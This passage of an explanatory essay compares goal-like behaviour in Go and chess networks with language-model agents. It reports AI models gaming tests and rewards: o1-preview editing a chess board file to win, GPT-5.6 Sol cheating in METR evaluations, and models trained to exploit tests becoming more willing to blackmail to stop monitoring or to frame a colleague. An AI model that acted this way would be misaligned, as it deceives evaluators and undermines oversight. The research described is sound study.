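This is a compact and fairly reliable piece of Go knowledge, but it is not a general procedure. The network uses separate machinery for ladders in each of the four directions instead of treating them as rotations of the same pattern. The researchers worked out the machinery for only one direction, using simple positions with a single blocking stone. Leela Zero also has known trouble telling when some large groups are down to their last liberty. Wu takes this as a sign that such networks build heuristics on top of heuristics, which nearly always work but leave errors in many unusual cases.

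*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports a similar collection of rules in a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Many of its units follow narrow rules for particular squares, such as "if this square was just played and those two are occupied, the piece between them changes colour". Together these rules track the board well without a general rule for flipping pieces. The network was never trained to win, so the result is evidence about how networks store knowledge but not about goals.

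McGrath and colleagues had earlier found human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network by training linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a concept from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it. A network could represent "my king is in danger" equally well whether its aim was to save the king or lose it.

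### Looking ahead inside one evaluation

A network that contained only rules about the present position could not be an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method, also represents future moves. They switched off the program's search and studied the policy network alone, a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

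They collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. The best line in each was at least three moves long: the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. They also used the weaker version to choose small changes to each board that spoiled the solution but had little effect on shallow rules of thumb. They then patched the network's activations on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square at a time.

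The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Measured in log odds, the most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on average.

A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One head often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, much larger than the effect of removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy. The same probe reached only 15 per cent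 on a network with random weights.

Patching and cutting weights change what the network does, so this evidence is stronger than evidence from probes alone. But it comes from puzzles chosen because they require looking ahead, and from a single line of play in each. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

Later work partly does that. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one sequence of moves, although this varies greatly with the position. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the network with simpler layers in which few units are active at a time. This let them follow separate tactical considerations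 through the network, and they found signs that it handles several in parallel.

This begins to look like the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described, but their definition also requires an objective that ranks the results. These experiments show that the network uses the likely future to choose a move, but none of them identifies what makes one future count as better than another.

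### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found cases in which the same chess network looks ahead correctly and then plays a different move. They used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer straight into the policy head to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They call a puzzle forgotten if a middle layer picks the winning move but the final output does not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

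The forgotten moves are mostly bold. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half, but the network prefers a quiet move in 68 per cent. The look-ahead mechanism still works in these positions, and cutting the same attention weight lowers the probability of the correct move here too. But the last layers shift the policy towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

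To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations near the end of the network in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before.

The intervention is less precise than the first figure suggests, because it also let the network solve a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold play helps in puzzles, so making the network bolder should help with many of them, whether or not a layer had already solved them. Pushing in random directions helped much less, which at least links the improvement to reduced caution.

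This is the closest known parallel to the second hypothesis about KataGo. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rates the position after the correct move above the position after the policy head's preferred move. The value head estimates the chance of winning better in these puzzles, while the policy head favours safer moves.

The training objective did not require this either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the program's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93 per cent of the visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play that move. They probably never did, so the network fell back on a preference for cautious moves that works well in other positions. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

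"Goal" is too strong a word for this caution, since nothing suggests that the network searches for safe positions. The evidence fits Turner's picture better, in which one learned tendency favors the sacrifice and another outweighs it. The full program also recovers the forgotten moves if it searches long enough, because the search gives the value head more influence.

KataGo's failure on rings differs in that its value head is as wrong as its policy head. This suggests that the network misjudges the position rather than overriding a correct judgement. The logit lens could test this more directly if applied to the last position in which KataGo could save its ring. If a middle layer ranked the rescuing move first and later layers dropped it, the loss would resemble a forgotten puzzle. If no layer ranked it first, the network probably never detected the danger.

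### A plan and what it is for

The clearest evidence of plans so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone, without a hand-written search. Using linear probes, they could predict from its activations where it would later walk and in which direction it would push each box. These plans improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different route, the agent often followed it.

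*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism in an agent of the same type. Some channels mark a box's path square by square, and learned filters extend the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target. When two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations remains. Activation strength therefore works rather like an estimate of how good the path is. This is closer to an internal objective than anything yet found in a Go or chess network.

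Even so, a good plan can serve more than one goal. The agent might be planning to finish the level or to get each box onto some target, and in most levels these require the same pushes. The CoinRun agent, too, could presumably work out how to reach the end of the level. To learn what a plan is for, researchers need situations in which the candidate goals conflict, or a part of the network they can change to direct the same skills towards a different goal.

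In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated mouse that had trained in mazes where the cheese always lay near the top right corner. Eleven channels in its network tracked the position of the cheese. By altering them, the researchers could often make the mouse head for a place of their choosing, and it still found its way through the maze. This is what one would expect if those channels held a goal.

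The mouse was drawn to the cheese, but also to the top right corner when the cheese lay elsewhere, and which one it headed for depended on the maze. This result doesn't fit neatly with either a single aim or mere habit. The network had several representations that steered it like goals, and they mattered more in some situations than in others.

A similar experiment in Go would begin with channels that track the safety of a group KataGo evaluates correctly. Researchers would choose a position in which KataGo can win only by sacrificing that group, then adjust the channels to make the group look safer or more endangered without changing the outcome. If KataGo still gave up the stones whenever doing so won the game, safety would be information it uses to win. If it began to defend them while its value head correctly predicted that this would lose, safety would be acting as a separate aim.

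## Do findings from games carry over to language-model agents?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict human text. Developers now also train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks with automatic tests. Many work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, reading files and issuing commands. An agent rewarded when the tests pass resembles a Go program that gets +1 when it wins, so KataGo's defeats could be a warning about language models too, depending on which features of Go caused them.

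### Learning from passed tests

In a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same problem. If answer $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that problem. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose one of four answers passes the tests and earns 1, while the others earn 0. Its advantage is 1.73, and theirs is −0.58. These numbers are the same whether the successful answer solves the problem or satisfies the tests in some way that their author overlooked.

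AlphaGo's search gives training more guidance than simple methods give a language model. In *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel points out that the search suggests a better choice at every move. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it gets a single result, and simple training methods then have to identify which tokens helped.

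A language model is often trained against a fixed set of tests, and anything the tests fail to check is a possible way to score points. The closest parallel in Go is victim-play, in which an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and anything KataGo misjudged was a possible way to win.

There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning makes language models exploit such gaps more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model recorded sales on the last day of a quarter and could meet its quota only by including sales that didn't count. In another, one task had no description, and the model could either report this or make up an answer in the right format.

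They compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. All four exploited the settings more often afterwards, by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in the coding tasks and rose by 43 per cent in the others. This pattern makes sense if the models learned the behaviour in training, which included many coding problems.

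Part of the increase may be due to greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

### A chess engine the models could not beat

In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, told seven language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models entered their moves through a shell, a text interface for giving commands to a computer. The shell also gave them ways to affect the game other than by playing chess.

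TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent, without any hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of trials. In one game it wrote in its notes that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then altered the record of where the pieces stood, which gave it a winning position.

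That note spells out the difference between the instruction and what the researchers meant, so this is an unusually clear case of specification gaming. But the study is weaker evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's newer reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, never tried to cheat, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers prompted them. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, but according to TIME, nobody outside the company knew whether this was a narrow patch or a broader change.

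*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models explain impossible events, says that Palisade's paper, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also reports such behaviour in OpenAI's later model o3. If so, o3 did not show the restraint of o1 and o3-mini. The study also points out that Palisade's design forces a conflict between honesty and reaching the goal. A model that can't win fairly has to lose or cheat, so the percentages don't show how often it would cheat in a game it could win.

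Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the numbers approximate because developers change their models without telling users. Wang and colleagues tested a fixed KataGo network, so anyone can repeat their matches, which is seldom possible with studies of commercial language models.

### One model, three time horizons

Exploits also make a model's capability harder to measure. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) had this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it tries to do better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

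An invented set of 30 tasks shows why this matters so much:

| Time a person needs | Solved as intended | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 90 to 70 to 40 per cent as tasks get longer, crossing 50 per cent at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 90 per cent even on the longest tasks, so the time horizon is longer than those tasks. If cheating is excluded, the rate on the longest tasks is 80 per cent, but only five of those tasks remain.

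METR's real estimates varied in the same way:

| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest estimate implausible. The lowest estimate could be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of the model.

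The adversary that beat KataGo poses a similar problem for Elo ratings. In both cases, using a single number for ability means assuming that success on one task, or against one opponent, predicts success on others, which is not true when there is an exploit.

### What else the model learns

A Go network only plays Go, so a trick it learns can't affect its behavior on other tasks. A language model that learns to exploit tests in training might also behave differently when it gives advice, answers moral questions or handles other people's email.

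*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a test of this with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers took 103 programming problems and made some of the tests wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways around the tests. In a control version, they closed these loopholes. They then measured how the models behaved in unrelated situations, including one where an agent could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced and another where it could gain influence by framing a colleague.

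| Training | Exploits the tests | Worse behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | No |
| Loopholes open | Yes | Yes |
| Loopholes open, with a prompt that calls exploiting them acceptable | Yes | Little or none |
| Documents that call exploiting acceptable, then loopholes open | Yes | Yes, more than without the documents |

The second and third rows make the most informative comparison. In both, the model learned to exploit nearly every problem and earned the same reward. Changing the prompt during training changed what else it learned, so the reward alone cannot explain the difference. Jose and Stastny suggest that human text already links this kind of cheating with bad character, and that the prompt prevents the model from making that connection.

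Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained the model on invented documents claiming that systems that exploit their rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to exploit the tests, it more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the exploiting had much effect alone. A network trained only on Go has no documents from which to learn such an association.

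The last row of the table suggests that asking models what they value can be misleading. After reading some 56,000 invented documents, the model spoke favourably of exploiting tests and defended this view when challenged. Yet after training it behaved worse than a model that had not read them, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. The documents had already raised the score somewhat before this training, mainly in the monitoring scenario, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

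Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of problems, and other models have given less consistent results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce an earlier Anthropic experiment. When the prompt described the exploits but told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway. But the worst of these runs averaged only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent misaligned answers over six tests, and the largest model barely changed.

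Learning to exploit a reward can affect a language model's behaviour in other situations, and this does not seem to require harmful training material. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) surveys earlier work in which researchers also found this effect after training GPT-4.1 on examples of reward gaming from which they had removed harmful behaviour. The size of the effect depends on the model and on how training presents the exploit.

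### A closed game and open tasks

These studies make the comparison with Go more plausible, but they also show how much the two settings differ.

| | Go program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | 361 points and a pass | Text, and often commands to a computer |
| What decides success | Code that applies complete rules | Tests, another model or a person, any of which may be wrong |
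| Starting point | Random weights | A network trained on human text |
| What a single result covers | The whole board | Whatever the grader checks |

One objection to the comparison is that a Go program that earns +1 under the mechanical count has won under those rules, while a language model that passes a flawed test is rewarded for work nobody wanted. In the ring attack, KataGo misjudged the ring but the scoring code counted the result correctly, so we learn little about bad graders from it. The pass attack is closer because people disputed the result, but there too the code applied the rules correctly.

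The gap is wider for much ordinary work. Lee (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) notes that most AI benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified results, whereas people at work may disagree about whether a job was done well. METR has begun to include less clear-cut tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The article followed METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

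Defenders of the comparison can reply that reinforcement learning has helped language models most in mathematics and coding, where computers can check the answers. These areas are the most like Go, and they are also where Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the largest increase in exploits. A weaker reward signal elsewhere would give a model more to exploit, so the critic's point strengthens the warning for open tasks. But it also means that the evidence has to come from language models, because we cannot learn from Go how often a grader will be wrong or how a model will respond.

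Training on human text is a more serious difference. KataGo had to learn what a ring was from positions, and it learned poorly even from many examples. A language model starts with many human concepts, including cheating, so one can tell it not to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried this by naming the exploit in each setting and forbidding it. These instructions almost eliminated exploits in the sales task but had a much smaller effect on the coding tasks. They add that users of a real system could not write such precise instructions because they would not know every exploit in advance.

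### Why Go agents leave the scorer alone

Unlike o1-preview in chess, none of the Go agents changed the record of the board or the code that scores it, because they had no way to do so. A Go agent can only place a stone or pass, and the program around it ignores anything else.

We can infer very little from this about what the agents aim at. An agent that aims to win under the rules and one that aims only to have a win recorded would prefer the same moves on a Go board, because the only way to have a win recorded there is to win. KataGo has never had a choice that would distinguish these aims, so we can't conclude from its honest games either that it respects the rules or that it would cheat if it could.

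One of the Go adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained used legal moves to exploit a flaw in its training set-up. It dragged out its games until they reached the move limit, because this was penalized less than a heavy defeat. The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its rivals by playing far away was also making legal moves. Limiting an agent to a few actions prevents tampering only if none of those actions can exploit a weakness in the surrounding software.

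Giving a model access to a computer makes its behaviour more informative, but doesn't settle what its objective is. In the chess study, o1-preview was told to win, and there is no sign that it was rewarded for each game. It may have taken the instruction literally, repeated a habit from its training on coding problems, or pursued anything that looked like success. A literal reading of the instructions becomes more likely if a clear prohibition stops the behaviour, as one nearly did in the sales task. The exploits that continued in the coding tasks despite a prohibition need some other explanation, but habit and pursuing reward would explain them equally well.

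Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A Go agent cannot hide its moves, so research on Go doesn't help with this problem.

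### How much Go can support

The best-supported lesson from Go is that strong average play does not guarantee sound play in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be unusually easy to achieve there. KataGo is far better than people on average, its opponents have few actions to choose from, and because winning is the only goal, better defence need not make it worse at the game. By contrast, a language model that refuses dangerous requests more often may also refuse harmless ones more often. Tseng and colleagues conclude that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

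KataGo is a counterexample to the assumption that a capable enough model will be reliable, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how language models will fail. The leading explanation of KataGo's blind spot is that both sides in self-play shared the same misjudgement. A language model that learns from human text and graded tasks is trained differently. Its weaknesses may be just as serious, but there is no reason to expect them to resemble KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups.

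A sceptic can also object that KataGo was not updated while its opponent trained against it, whereas a company can watch for attacks and update its model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while an attacker is still learning. However, their repeated repairs to KataGo stopped known attacks much better than new ones, so a company's updates would have to keep pace with new attacks. Updates also would not protect copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

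The other lesson that carries over is that rewarding an outcome does not determine how an agent achieves it. AlphaGo gave away points because they didn't affect its reward, and a language model can skip the work if the tests don't require it. Better tests can help. Closing the loopholes stopped the exploits in Jose and Stastny's experiment, but the researchers had chosen the loopholes and knew where they were. The patch that stopped KataGo from passing early also worked as intended until another adversary learned to exploit the patch.

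Current evidence suggests that training a language model on outcomes does not necessarily lead it to pursue reward by any means available, because the same kind of training has produced both cheating and restraint. When o1-preview could not win at chess by ordinary play, it tried to cheat, which might lead one to expect more skilful cheating from stronger models. But o1 and o3-mini faced the same opponent and kept to the rules, and other models learned to exploit tests but changed little otherwise. A developer who relies on restraint still needs to know where it came from, and the chess study could not establish whether o1 and o3-mini had learned a general reluctance to cheat or only to avoid this particular trick.
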